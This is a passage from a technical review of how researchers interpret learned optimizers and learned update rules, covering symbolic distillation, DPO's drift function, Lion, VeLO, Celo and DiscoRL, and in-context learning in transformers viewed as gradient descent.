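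For LSTM optimizers that see only raw gradients, like the one behind the example equation, the appendix gives R² values of 0.46 and 0.54, so the formulas miss about half of what these networks did. When the group repeated one of the searches without sinh, tanh and related functions, R² dropped only from 0.54 to 0.53, so it would be unwise to read much into the presence of these functions in that formula.

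### Replacing the network with its formula

Zheng and colleagues meta-trained several optimizers on one small digit classifier and tested them on a deeper one. They then ran the same test with the distilled formulas. The table shows the loss each reached, where lower is better:

| Learned optimizer | Complexity of formula | Loss with network | Loss with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients, improved meta-training | 220.6 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
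| Two preprocessed inputs | 104.7 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Two preprocessed inputs, improved meta-training | 121.4 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Two preprocessed inputs, smaller network | 80.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Three preprocessed inputs, smaller network | 67.0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The simplest rule loses almost nothing and the most complex one loses a lot. Results varied between runs, with spreads of 0.04 to 0.19 around these averages, so the small differences in the lower rows may be noise.

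The preprocessing explains much of the simplicity. The two inputs are the gradient and its running average, each divided by the root of a running average of squared gradients. This hand-designed step already does most of Adam's computation, so the network only had to learn roughly a weighted sum of softly clipped inputs, which the search found easily. The search had the most trouble with the raw-gradient optimizer, whose network had to learn the equivalent of momentum and normalization itself, though a formula would have explained the most in that case.

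The raw-gradient LSTM also produced three formulas whose structure differed with the meta-training task. One resembled Adam, and another was gradient descent plus a correction that depended on whether the last two gradients had the same sign. When used to train ResNet-50, the three formulas reached accuracies of 13%, 70% and 83%. The optimizer with three preprocessed inputs produced formulas with the same form on every task but different coefficients, and these reached between 91% and 94%. The LSTM may have learned a different rule for each task, but with fits near 0.5, the search may equally have found different parts of a similar rule.

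The group then retuned the best formula's coefficients on ResNet-50, which raised its accuracy to 95.4%, compared with 95.3% for the best momentum setting they tried. The retuned formula was a new optimizer and no longer described the network it came from.

### Measuring memory and complexity

Zheng and colleagues also proposed two numbers for comparing learned optimizers. They call one the temporal perception field. It is the average age of the gradients that an optimizer uses, weighted by how much each one counts:

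Σ i |cᵢ| / Σ |cᵢ|

Gradient descent uses only the current gradient, so the weighted average age of its gradients is 0 steps. Momentum weights a gradient i steps old in proportion to βⁱ, which gives an average age of β/(1 − β), or 9 steps for β = 0.9.

This calculation assumes an unlimited history. With a window of 20 steps, momentum at β = 0.9 would score 6.2. At β = 0.99 it would score 9.2 instead of the true value of 99, so the window strongly affects the score of any optimizer with a long memory.

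It also makes the published values hard to interpret. The paper uses a 20-step window unless it specifies otherwise. The oldest gradient in that window is 19 steps old, so no average can exceed 19, yet the paper reports 25.2 and 27.4 for the two raw-gradient LSTMs. These values must come from a longer window or a different calculation, and the paper mentions neither.

The other number, mapping complexity, is the complexity score of the simplest formula that matches the optimizer to within a set tolerance. It depends heavily on what counts as an input. Zheng and colleagues give Adam a complexity of 1 if its normalized average is an input. For momentum computed from raw gradients, they give an approximate formula that comes to about 400 at β = 0.9. That is far above every learned optimizer they measured, although few people would call momentum more complicated than a trained LSTM.

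The group suggested that optimizers with a longer memory converge faster on familiar problems and that simpler ones adapt better to new problems. Six closely related optimizers are too few to establish either claim.

### A formula that people wrote by hand

The most successful rewriting so far is in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022). Lu, Kuba and colleagues plotted what a network had learned and wrote a formula that imitated the plot, without using an automatic search for equations.

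The network was part of a reinforcement learning method. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The advantage A estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average. Let r be the action's new probability divided by its old one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method, adjusts the policy to increase the average of

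rA − ReLU((r − clip(r)) A)

where clip(r) forces r into a narrow range such as 0.8 to 1.2, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second term cancels any gain from moving further in the favoured direction once r is outside the range. PPO therefore stops pushing a good action's probability up after a 20% increase, and stops pushing a bad one's down after a 20% decrease.

Lu and colleagues replaced the second term, called the drift function, with a small network and meta-trained it on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. An ordinary optimizer still updated the agent's parameters, so the result was a learned training objective rather than, strictly, a learned optimizer. Interpreting it poses much the same problem.

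All the network's inputs were functions of r and A, so a single heat map could show everything it did. Like an update function, the map plotted the direction and strength of the push for each possible input. Two features stood out:

- **Rollback.** When a bad action has already become much less likely, the learned objective pushes its probability back up. PPO merely stops pushing it down. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a way to keep trying actions that look poor at the moment.
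- **Cautious optimism.** For good actions the push fades gradually where PPO's stops abruptly, and it eventually disappears for extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors.

Sharp spikes also appeared near r = 1. Adding them to the formula did not improve performance, so the group left them out and guessed that they were by-products of the network's design.

The formula for the drift function is

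- ReLU( (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2) ) when A ≥ 0
- ReLU( log(r)A − 0.6 tanh(log(r)A / 0.6) ) when A < 0

Both features can be derived from the formula with a little calculus. For an advantage of −1, the push on the probability turns from downward to upward once r has fallen to about 0.56. For an advantage of −2, it turns at about 0.70, so the worse an action looks, the less its probability has to fall before the push reverses. When an action's probability has already doubled, the push is 0.79 for an advantage of 1 but only 0.13 for an advantage of 5.

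The group tested the formula on other simulated robots and on small Atari-style games, none of which were used in meta-training. It matched the network and beat PPO in most of the robot environments, even though the group had chosen the remaining settings for PPO and did not retune them. Policies trained with either the network or the formula also kept choosing more varied actions than PPO's did. This similarity counts in the formula's favour, since the group built it to imitate the shape of the objective and not this side effect. The group did not establish that the extra variety improves the results.

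Unlike the optimizer that Maheswaranathan and colleagues reduced to a single momentum term, this learned rule outperformed the standard method, and a short formula kept the improvement. But a rule with two underlying quantities is far easier to reduce to a formula than a recurrent network with a long memory. Lu and colleagues warn that the learned objective may have overfitted to details of the PPO code they built on.

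The formula also makes one guarantee easy to prove. *Mirror Learning* (2022) showed that a class of methods can only improve the policy from one update to the next. Drift functions in this class must never be negative, and their value and slope must both be zero at r = 1. Checking these conditions for the formula takes only a few lines. The guarantee assumes that each update finds the best policy for the current objective, but in practice each update only takes a few steps of gradient ascent.

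### When the search returns the wrong formula

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested symbolic distillation more systematically. It compared five ways to obtain a learning algorithm: meta-training a network, distilling that network into another of the same size, distilling it into a smaller one, distilling it into a formula, and asking a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose code. It applied symbolic distillation to three kinds of algorithm: Lu and colleagues' learned objective, a simple learned optimizer with 8 inputs, and OPEN, a larger learned optimizer with 20 inputs.

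Most of the meta-training used either Ant or four small games. The group tested the algorithms on ten environments, with 16 runs each. Because of the cost, they meta-trained each algorithm only once, so repeating the meta-training might have given different results.

The formulas for the learned objective performed about as well as the network in familiar environments and often slightly better in new ones.

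The formulas did badly for the optimizer with 8 inputs. The version meta-trained on Ant had already failed to learn, so there was nothing worth distilling. The formula from the games gave undefined numbers in new environments, possibly because it keeps moving parameters in the same direction after training has converged. It ends in a ReLU, so its output is never negative, and at zero gradient the output is about 0.0015 for every parameter.

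OPEN's formulas failed completely. The one from Ant amounts to

−0.00041 − 0.00014 × tanh(exp(|log m|)) × noise

where log m is derived from a slow running average of the gradient. The tanh term always lies between 0.76 and 1, so the output is practically a constant plus random noise. It doesn't depend on the direction of the gradient at all. Anyone can see what this formula does, and it tells them nothing about how OPEN trains an agent.

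A search that minimizes average error can easily end up with a formula like this, because a constant near the average output limits the error when the search doesn't find how the output depends on 20 inputs. Goldie and colleagues did not try to distil recurrent algorithms. With 19 inputs and a window of 20 steps, one of them would have required 380 variables.

Goldie and colleagues' software can pick an equation by weighing accuracy against length, but they consistently got better results in reinforcement learning by picking the most accurate equation. They don't explain why. This seems to contradict the collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw at a complexity of 200, but Goldie and colleagues capped their equations at a size of 40 or 60 and may never have reached the point where extra length does harm. They also fitted the equations to a large batch of artificial inputs instead of recordings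 from real training, which may have reduced overfitting.

The group rated the formulas' interpretability as medium overall, because the many constants obscured what the formulas did. It also advised against expecting the formulas to outperform the network. It rated the language model's code as more readable, partly because the code came with explanations. But that code is a different algorithm, usually a variation on a known one that the group had supplied as a starting point, so it explains nothing about the trained network.

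### Reading a rule and understanding it

The optimizer Lion never needed distilling. Chen, Liang and colleagues presented it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), after a search that evolved programs directly. As Goldie and colleagues note, a single run of the search evaluated 30,000 candidates, even though it started from hand-designed optimizers. The winning rule fits on three lines:

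c = β₁ m(k) + (1 − β₁) g(k)

x(k+1) = x(k) − α [sign(c) + λ x(k)]

m(k+1) = β₂ m(k) + (1 − β₂) g(k)

Lion keeps a running average m of the gradient, blends it with the current gradient, and uses only the sign of the result. The term λx(k) is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The formula gives the whole rule, so a programmer could implement Lion in minutes.

It is not obvious what Lion minimizes, because it can stop where the gradient is not zero, whereas gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero. If a parameter's gradient is always positive, the sign term in Lion's update is always 1, and the parameter falls until weight decay balances that term, at x = −1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient.

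Rearranging the second line shows that this is a general limit:

x(k+1) = (1 − αλ) x(k) − α sign(c)

If x(k) is between −1/λ and 1/λ, then the size of x(k+1) is at most (1 − αλ)/λ + α, which equals 1/λ. So a parameter inside this range stays there, and the rule pulls in any that start outside. *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, a later analysis, builds on this and explains Lion as minimizing the loss subject to a limit of 1/λ on the size of every parameter. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10.

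Without changing the formula, this analysis let people predict the effect of a new value of λ and see that a setting which looks like gentle shrinkage also imposes a hard limit. Symbolic distillation produces only the formula. At best, this makes such an analysis possible, but someone still has to do it.

A recent search for update rules has produced many formulas that still lack such an account. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (Finkelstein and Brum, 2026) evolved equations directly from the ingredients of standard optimizers and tested them on 30 small problems, each pairing one of three tiny networks with one of ten mathematical functions to learn. In 25 cases, it found a rule that beat the best standard optimizer after tuning.

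The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Training lasted only 10 passes through the data, and four of the five failures involved the largest network. The tuned standard optimizers were also at a disadvantage. Finkelstein and Brum tried no learning rate above 0.0001 for Adam, whereas the evolved equations could use a built-in constant of 0.5. Several of the best settings for the standard optimizers were at the top of the range tried, so a higher rate might have done better. The researchers call the study preliminary.

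On two of the problems, one of the best rules had the form

new weight = C₁ × (running average of the gradient) + C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are fixed numbers. The old weight doesn't appear in it. If the gradients faded away, as they should when training succeeds, every weight would end up at the same value, C₂, and the network would lose what it had learned. The benchmark scores give no hint of this problem, but it is obvious from the formula.

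The best rules had no common structure, and many algebraically different ones performed about equally well. This is a difficulty for symbolic distillation too, because a formula that trains models as well as the original network may still work quite differently from it.

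## Larger learned update rules: VeLO and DiscoRL

VeLO is the obvious optimizer for testing the 2020 claim. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) presented it as a general-purpose optimizer that needs no tuning, and two of them had also worked on the 2020 study. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips, and the tasks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers.

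### How VeLO computes a step

A model's parameters are grouped into tensors, such as one layer's weight matrix or its biases. VeLO runs an LSTM with 512 units for each tensor and a much smaller network, with two hidden layers of four units, for each individual parameter. The LSTM produces the small network's weights by mixing sets of weights learned during meta-training. Each tensor therefore has its own update rule, which can change at every step.

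VeLO uses this arrangement to limit computation. The network that runs once per parameter has to be tiny, but the LSTM can be large because it runs only once per tensor. Even so, VeLO takes about 46 times as long per parameter as plain gradient descent.

For a tensor x, the update is

0.001 · d · e^(0.001c) · ‖x‖

Here d is the small network's output for each parameter, c is a number from the LSTM that scales the steps of the whole tensor, and ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector. Doubling every weight in a tensor doubles its steps if d and c stay the same. (The paper says that a second output of the small network also enters the update, but the printed formula omits it.)

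The inputs go well beyond the gradient:

- Running averages of the gradient at decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and of its square. The small network gets the values for its own parameter, and the LSTM gets statistics for the tensor.
- The training loss, averaged over ten timescales and converted into signals that are near −1 when the loss is falling, 0 when it is flat and 1 when it is diverging.
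- The fraction of training completed, as nine numbers of the form tanh(10(t/T − s)), where t is the current step, T is the planned total and s runs from 0.03 to 1.1. Each number acts as a soft switch that flips when training passes the fraction s. Halfway through, the switch for 0.4 is at 0.76 and the switch for 0.6 is at −0.76.
- A context signal shared between tensors, which keeps the largest value of each of its components across all of them.

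For software reasons, Metz and colleagues had to run some language-model experiments without the shared context. On a model with 300 million parameters, VeLO still did about as well as a tuned hand-designed optimizer. They did not train the same model with the context, so it is unclear what the context contributes.

### What each of the 2020 tools would need

Metz and colleagues listed reverse-engineering VeLO, using the 2020 study's approach, as an open question and wrote that understanding what it does is "currently difficult". A search of arXiv for papers from 2023 onwards found no such analysis, although a single search could easily miss one. The requirements for applying the tools to VeLO are therefore inferred here from its architecture, not taken from a published result.

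To plot an update function for the 2020 optimizers, it was enough to fix the state. For VeLO, a researcher would also have to fix the loss, the training progress, the context and all the other gradients in the tensor. The other gradients matter because VeLO divides each of the small network's inputs by its typical size across the tensor. If one gradient in a large tensor doubles, the corresponding input roughly doubles. If all of them double, it hardly changes. The same optimizer in the same state would thus give two quite different curves, and neither would be wrong. (The LSTM does receive the overall size of the gradients, so it could still respond to the second change by rewriting the small network.)

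VeLO is easier to study than a GRU in one respect. At any given moment, its update rule for a tensor is a network with eight hidden units, which a researcher could plot in many ways. It is harder to explain why the LSTM produced that network's weights.

Fixed points are a more basic problem because VeLO's progress signal changes at every step, so its state can't be expected to settle during a normal run. A researcher could freeze the signal at, say, 50%, hold the loss inputs constant, search for fixed points, and repeat this at other stages. The results would be useful only if the state settles much faster than the signal changes, which is doubtful near the end of training, when VeLO's behaviour changes quickly.

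VeLO is also awkward to linearize at zero gradient, where the 2020 group did most of its linearization, because the typical size of the gradients is then zero and dividing by it is undefined. *PyLO* (Janson, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), which reimplements VeLO and a simpler learned optimizer, describes the usual remedy of dividing an input f by √(average of f² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. The result is nearly linear in f below about √ε, but above that the overall scale cancels out. A linearization at zero would therefore describe only gradients that are probably too small to matter, and it would make more sense to linearize around gradients from a real run.

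Linearization would also find momentum regardless of what VeLO had learned. The designers built in running averages that depend only on their own past and the new gradient, so their decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 will appear among the eigenvalues. It would be more interesting to know how heavily the small network relies on each average, and how that changes during training.

Schedules should be easier to study in VeLO than in the 2020 group's optimizers. The group had to feed those optimizers zeros to expose a clock hidden in the state, but VeLO takes its clock as an input, so a researcher could vary it from 0 to 100% while keeping everything else fixed. VeLO's LSTM might also track time internally, which a researcher could test by freezing the external clock and checking whether the steps still change.

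### Step sizes, schedules and batch sizes

Metz and colleagues mostly treated VeLO as a black box and recorded what it did. They trained several small models and measured the average step size for each tensor. Within one model, these averages differed by as much as six orders of magnitude, far more than with any hand-designed optimizer they examined.

They did not trace the source of this spread. For the factor e^(0.001c) to produce a millionfold difference on its own, c would have to differ by about 13,800 between two tensors, so much of the spread probably comes from the lengths of the tensors and the different small networks. It was a surprise that the 2020 MNIST optimizer treated different layers differently, but VeLO's designers built in this ability by giving each tensor its own LSTM.

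Over a run, the steps grew quickly, shrank quickly, and then grew slowly until they shrank again near the end. The beginning and end resemble the warm-up and decay that people use. The researchers had not seen the slow growth in between before. These curves don't directly show a learning rate, because step size also depends on the gradients and on the length of the tensor.

The group also varied the planned length of training from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and at every length the loss fell sharply just before the end. Meta-training would have rewarded this pattern because it scored VeLO only on the final loss, not on the average over the run. Metz and colleagues warn that the loss can level off or rise in the middle of a run.

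VeLO also took smaller steps on wider Transformers, as people do when they tune learning rates by hand.

Larger batches allow fewer training steps for the same amount of data, but beyond a critical batch size the final loss gets worse. On two small Transformers, VeLO's critical batch size was about ten times that of the hand-designed optimizers. The advantage did not appear on Transformers with 100 million parameters. Metz and colleagues attribute its absence to the difference between those models and the meta-training tasks, but they have no explanation for the mechanism behind the advantage on the smaller models.

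*VeLO: Training Versatile Learned Optimizers by Scaling Up* comes closest to looking inside the optimizer with a two-dimensional map of the LSTM's outputs. The map shows a sample of 800,000 from the 35 million outputs recorded on about 100 tasks, and places similar outputs near one another. Outputs from similar tasks lie close together, as do outputs from similar stages of training. This suggests that the LSTM produces different rules for different situations, but the map doesn't show how the rules differ.

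### Experiments that changed VeLO's inputs

Two experiments come closer to causal interventions, although the group ran one of them for a practical purpose.

In the first, the group trained an image classifier twice, giving VeLO the training loss in one run and the validation loss, measured on images held back from training, in the other. The gradients came from the training images both times. When VeLO received the training loss, the classifier overfitted, meaning that it kept improving on the training images while getting worse on the held-back ones. When VeLO received the validation loss, it began taking smaller steps as overfitting set in, and the classifier seemed to overfit less. Meta-training had never involved a validation loss, so VeLO probably slows down whenever the loss it receives stops falling. The experiment covered only one task. Feeding VeLO invented loss curves that rise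 at different times and by different amounts would show how general the response is.

The other experiment asked how to continue training after VeLO has reached its planned last step. The group compared four methods on 620 tasks:

| Method | State | Progress signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Kept | Runs past 100% | Worst of the four on 52% of tasks |
| Restart | Cleared | Back to zero | Second worst, often with a large spike in the loss |
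| Reset the steps | Kept | Back to zero | Best of the four on 25% of tasks |
| Extend the plan | Kept | Recalculated for the longer total | Best of the four on 49% of tasks |

Both the state and the signal affect the result, since restarting differs from resetting the steps only in the state, and resetting the steps differs from extending the plan only in the signal. The spike after a restart also occurred when VeLO took over a model that Adam had partly trained. During meta-training, VeLO always started from random weights, where there is no progress to lose, so its first updates may be too large for a trained model.

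### An independent test

Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks of their own benchmark, and was more than four times as fast on about half. Those tasks resembled the ones used in meta-training. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four tasks from an outside benchmark, against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings. After a fixed number of steps, the training losses were:

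| Task | VeLO | Best hand-designed optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.1229 | 0.1220 |
| Reconstructing medical scans | 0.2804 | 0.2692 |
| Classifying images | 0.1046 | 0.0470 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0153 | 0.0165 |

Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO is not consistently better and does not train faster. They also dispute that it has nothing to tune, because the user has to supply the planned number of steps. When they set this number to match the full time limit, VeLO reached the target training loss on the molecules but not on the adverts. When they set it 25% lower, VeLO reached the target on the adverts but not on the molecules.

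The two evaluations differ even on which tasks suit VeLO. Metz and colleagues found that it did worst on the molecules, and that on the images it matched the training loss of the best of 20 Adam settings but overfitted badly. In the later test, it had the lowest validation loss of all the optimizers on the images. The baselines and training budgets also differed, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Researchers would need to establish which tasks VeLO trains models well on before they could explain why it does.

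### Celo separates the schedule from the rule

Celo, from Moudgil and colleagues, is easier to study in parts. Its update rule is a small network applied to each parameter. A separate scheduler, an LSTM with 64 units, receives only the loss and the training progress and produces one number that multiplies every parameter's step. The group trained the update rule first, froze it, and then trained the scheduler. The two stages took 24 GPU-hours in total.

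The group could therefore remove or replace either part. They scored each optimizer on 17 unfamiliar tasks by dividing tuned Adam's final loss by the optimizer's and averaging the middle half of the results, so a score above 1 beats Adam. Celo scored 1.20. It scored 0.99 without its scheduler and 1.06 with Adam's update rule in place of the learned one. When the group trained the scheduler and update rule together, the score fell to 0.89.

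The 2020 study could not determine how much each of its mechanisms contributed. Here the ablations give a rough estimate for two components, but only because the designers had already separated them. The ablations don't explain what the learned update rule does better than Adam's.

The scheduler outputs the multiplier itself, so a plot of its output shows the schedule directly. The schedule typically warms up, then rises and falls in several cycles that stretch to fit the planned length and vary with the task. Giving the scheduler statistics about individual tensors did not help (1.19), which suggests that VeLO's elaborate per-tensor control is not always necessary. The comparison with VeLO itself is less informative because it leaves out the released VeLO. The group instead retrained a smaller version on Celo's four meta-training tasks, and that version scored about 1.0.

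A fixed-point search would probably work better on Celo's scheduler than on VeLO, because the scheduler is small, has few inputs and outputs a single number. The search would still require holding the scheduler's progress signal constant.

Janson and colleagues found that adding ordinary learning rate schedules and weight decay to learned optimizers substantially improved performance in some cases. If the learned schedules had already been ideal for those tasks, adding another would not have helped, so meta-training evidently leaves room for improvement. They also note that VeLO is seldom used. Their software makes experiments on VeLO faster, raising the training speed of one image model from 50 to 191 images per second.

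### Stability depends on the model being trained

VeLO became unreliable on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged because the activations kept growing. Adding a small penalty on the size of the weights fixed this.

Metz and colleagues attribute the growth to the model being so much larger than the meta-training tasks. The update formula may also have contributed. Its steps are proportional to the tensor's length, ‖x‖, so larger weights lead to larger steps, which can make the weights larger still. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a simple test would be to remove the factor ‖x‖ partway through a diverging run.

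A researcher can't answer questions like this from an optimizer's fixed points alone. For example, when momentum with β = 0.9 is used on a quadratic loss with curvature λ, the optimizer's own eigenvalue is 0.9 at any learning rate α, so the velocity decays to zero without new gradients. But each step changes the parameter, which changes the next gradient, and training diverges if αλ exceeds 2(1 + β), or 3.8. To detect this instability, a researcher has to linearize the optimizer and the model together.

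Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein also used dynamical-systems analysis in *A closer look at learned optimization* (2022). According to Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata's *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023), they studied the stability of learned optimizers on noisy quadratic losses and used the results to design a more stable optimizer called STAR. Dynamical-systems analysis therefore carried over to later work on learned optimizers, but its purpose was to design a better optimizer rather than explain an existing one.

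STAR did poorly in the VeLO comparison. On the median task, its best version reached a loss that tuned Adam could reach in half as many steps. But that version had been meta-trained on only one task, so the result is weak evidence about the value of the stability analysis.

### Symmetries in the updates

Sobotka and colleagues also experimented on small LSTM optimizers that they meta-trained on networks with 20 hidden neurons. They studied the updates rather than the optimizer state, so their methods would work on VeLO or any other optimizer.

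One set of measurements used symmetries. A classifier's output does not change if the same number is added to all the biases in its last layer, because the final step compares the classes with one another. The gradients for those biases therefore always sum to zero, as 3, −1 and −2 do. Gradient descent multiplies them all by the same number, so its updates also sum to zero. If an optimizer clips gradients at 2, these become 2, −1 and −2, which sum to −1.

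The learned optimizers violated such constraints more than gradient descent and Adam did, especially at the start of training, when the loss was falling fastest. When the group penalized violations during meta-training, the resulting optimizers were much slower. The group concluded that being free to violate the constraints matters for performance.

A simpler possible explanation is that the penalty slowed training by making the optimizer take smaller steps. The penalty was on the absolute size of the violation, which an optimizer can reduce by taking smaller steps. Step size also confounds the measurements of the violation, because the learned optimizers took their largest steps at the start. Dividing each violation by the size of the step would separate the effect of the violation from that of step size.

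The group also compared the noise in gradients with the noise in updates, which arises because each batch contains different examples. Extreme values were rarer in the learned optimizers' updates than in the gradients. Clipping would produce this, so the result fits the 2020 findings, but the experiment doesn't show that clipping is the cause.

### DiscoRL and predictions without names

In 2025, Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* in *Nature*. Their learned rule, DiscoRL, sets targets for an agent's outputs, and an ordinary optimizer adjusts the agent's parameters to bring the outputs closer to those targets. DiscoRL is therefore not strictly a learned optimizer.

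The agent produces a policy and several sets of predictions. Some predictions have a conventional meaning, such as the reward to expect from an action, but others are vectors of numbers whose meaning nobody specified. A meta-trained network takes a segment of the agent's experience and sets targets for both the policy and the predictions. Meta-training could thus give these vectors whatever meaning helped agents learn. The resulting rule can't be drawn as a single heat map, as Lu and colleagues' learned objective could, because the meaning of some of its quantities is also learned.

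Oh and colleagues found that, as agents played games, the predictions tended to spike before rewards and before changes in how varied the agent's actions were. They then trained networks to read future events from the predictions, as a probe does. The predictions contained information about large upcoming rewards that was missing from the policy and the ordinary value estimates.

The researchers also changed DiscoRL's predictions at a later moment, and this altered the targets for earlier ones. DiscoRL therefore uses its own later predictions in place of outcomes that have not happened yet, a standard technique in hand-designed reinforcement learning called bootstrapping. When they blocked bootstrapping by setting the relevant inputs to zero, performance dropped substantially. It dropped further when they also hid the predictions from the calculation of the policy's targets, so the rule was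 using the predictions to determine how the agent should act.

As with momentum in 2020, the clearest finding was that meta-training had rediscovered a known technique. But Oh and colleagues found this using probes and interventions, without analyzing update functions or fixed points. Their experiments show that the unnamed predictions matter and give some idea of what they contain, but do not provide a rule that someone could write down and run in place of DiscoRL.

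## Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

VeLO and DiscoRL came from meta-training that was meant to produce learning algorithms, but transformers may contain an optimizer that their training was not meant to produce. A language model given a few English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, will often supply the French, although its weights don't change. This is called in-context learning. The network must infer the task from the examples as it processes the prompt, and in 2022 two groups suggested that it might do so by gradient descent.

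In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer keeps a small model in its activations and trains it on the examples in the prompt. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) hypothesized more specifically that the transformer constructs a loss from the examples and lowers it by gradient steps as the data pass through its layers.

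On this account, training the transformer is the outer loop of meta-training, and processing one prompt is the inner loop. The optimizer is encoded in the transformer's weights, while the parameters it adjusts exist only as activations. The second group called such transformers mesa-optimizers. The name fits loosely, because Hubinger and colleagues required an explicitly represented objective, and the simplest version of the algorithm never computes its loss.

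Both groups studied linear regression, not language. A prompt contains inputs xᵢ (here x is an input, not a parameter) with labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where w is a hidden weight vector. The prompt ends with a new input x_q, and the transformer has to predict its label. Because every training prompt has a new w, memorizing answers from earlier prompts doesn't help.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

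An attention layer computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for each position that the current one can attend to. The layer scores each of those positions by the dot product of its key with the query, then sums the values, weighted by the scores. Before summing, standard transformers apply a softmax to the scores, which makes them positive and sum to 1. Linear attention omits the softmax.

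Let the keys be the inputs xᵢ, the values the labels yᵢ, and the query the new input x_q. If the layer's weights also multiply the result by η/N, where N is the number of examples, then it outputs

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

Now fit a linear model by gradient descent instead, with the loss

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step with learning rate η gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. This model's prediction for x_q equals the attention layer's output.

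With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and η = 0.2, the attention layer computes 0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 3. Gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, which also predicts 3.

A second layer can take a second step without storing w, because the first layer also subtracts the current predictions from the labels in the prompt, leaving 1 and 2. Applying the same formula to these differences gives 0.1 × (1×1×3 + 2×2×3) = 1.5, which raises the prediction from 3 to 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent gets the same answer by moving w to 1.5. The exact solution is w = 2, which predicts 6, and each further step halves the remaining error.

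With η = 0.4, a single step would have reached 6. But a trained layer has to use the same learning rate for every prompt, and when the inputs have several dimensions, one rate usually doesn't suit every direction.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which introduced the regression setup, had already used the formula under another name. It compared transformers with a simple baseline that estimates w as the average of the products yᵢxᵢ, which is the same as taking one gradient step from zero with η = 1.

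Akyürek and colleagues gave a longer construction. They showed that a single transformer layer can move, multiply, divide, or add and rescale parts of its activations, then chained nine such operations to perform one gradient step on one example. They gave a similar construction for ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large weights.

Neither recipe shows what training produces. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer needs particular parameter values to carry out such an algorithm, and that training might never find them.

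### Matching predictions

To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten inputs and ten examples. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, at the learning rate that worked best, on 10,000 new problems. The two methods had identical losses and arrived at almost identical linear models.

Both methods also failed in the same way when the group made the inputs larger than in training. The trained layer's loss rose just as gradient descent's did, because the learning rate of gradient descent was now too high. This shared failure is better evidence than agreement on familiar problems, where any two good methods will agree. The group also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had run only once in training. With the same damping applied to both methods, their losses fell together step by step.

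The larger models that Akyürek and colleagues trained behaved differently. Their main transformer had 16 layers and worked on problems with eight inputs. Its predictions were closest to those of exact least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01, and clearly further from those of one step of gradient descent. When they added noise to the labels, the best match became ridge regression with the penalty that statistical theory recommends for that amount of noise.

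The closest algorithm also depended on the model's depth. Models with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. So even in one of the two papers that proposed it, gradient descent was not the best description of every model.

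A match with least squares is weak evidence of how a transformer works, because least squares is the best possible answer to a noise-free problem of this kind and a well-trained network will approach it whatever method it uses. The models also needed less memory than the group's ridge regression procedure, which requires a hidden state that grows with the square of the number of inputs. A hidden state about twice the number of inputs was enough to come close to ridge-like solutions, so these transformers had probably found a different method.

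### Matching weights

With a single linear layer, researchers can compare the weights directly. Many different weights compute the same function, since multiplying one pair of matrices by a number and dividing the other pair by it leaves the output unchanged. After von Oswald and colleagues corrected for this, the trained weights visibly matched the construction. Averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer with the same loss, which could easily have failed if they had reached the same answers in different ways.

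Deeper models outperformed plain gradient descent. The group could describe them with a variant it called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every layer:

x ← (I − γ XXᵀ) x

The matrix XXᵀ records how strongly the inputs vary in each direction, so the transformation shrinks the inputs most along the directions where they vary most. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another. With γ = 0.5, these sums become 0.25 and 0.09. The ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest falls from 10 to less than 3, so a single learning rate suits both directions better.

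For a two-layer model that applied the same layer twice, averaging the model's weights with the GD++ weights worked again. For a model with five separate layers, GD++ matched the predictions almost perfectly once the group tuned a learning rate and a γ for each layer, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The group suspected that its correction was too simple for deep models. The five-layer model may instead do something slightly different that happens to give similar predictions.

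Other comparisons of "weights" in this literature actually compare predictions. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, gave a transformer many queries with the same examples and found the weights w that best explained its answers. This shows which linear model the transformer ends up with, but not how it computes that model.

### Probes for intermediate results

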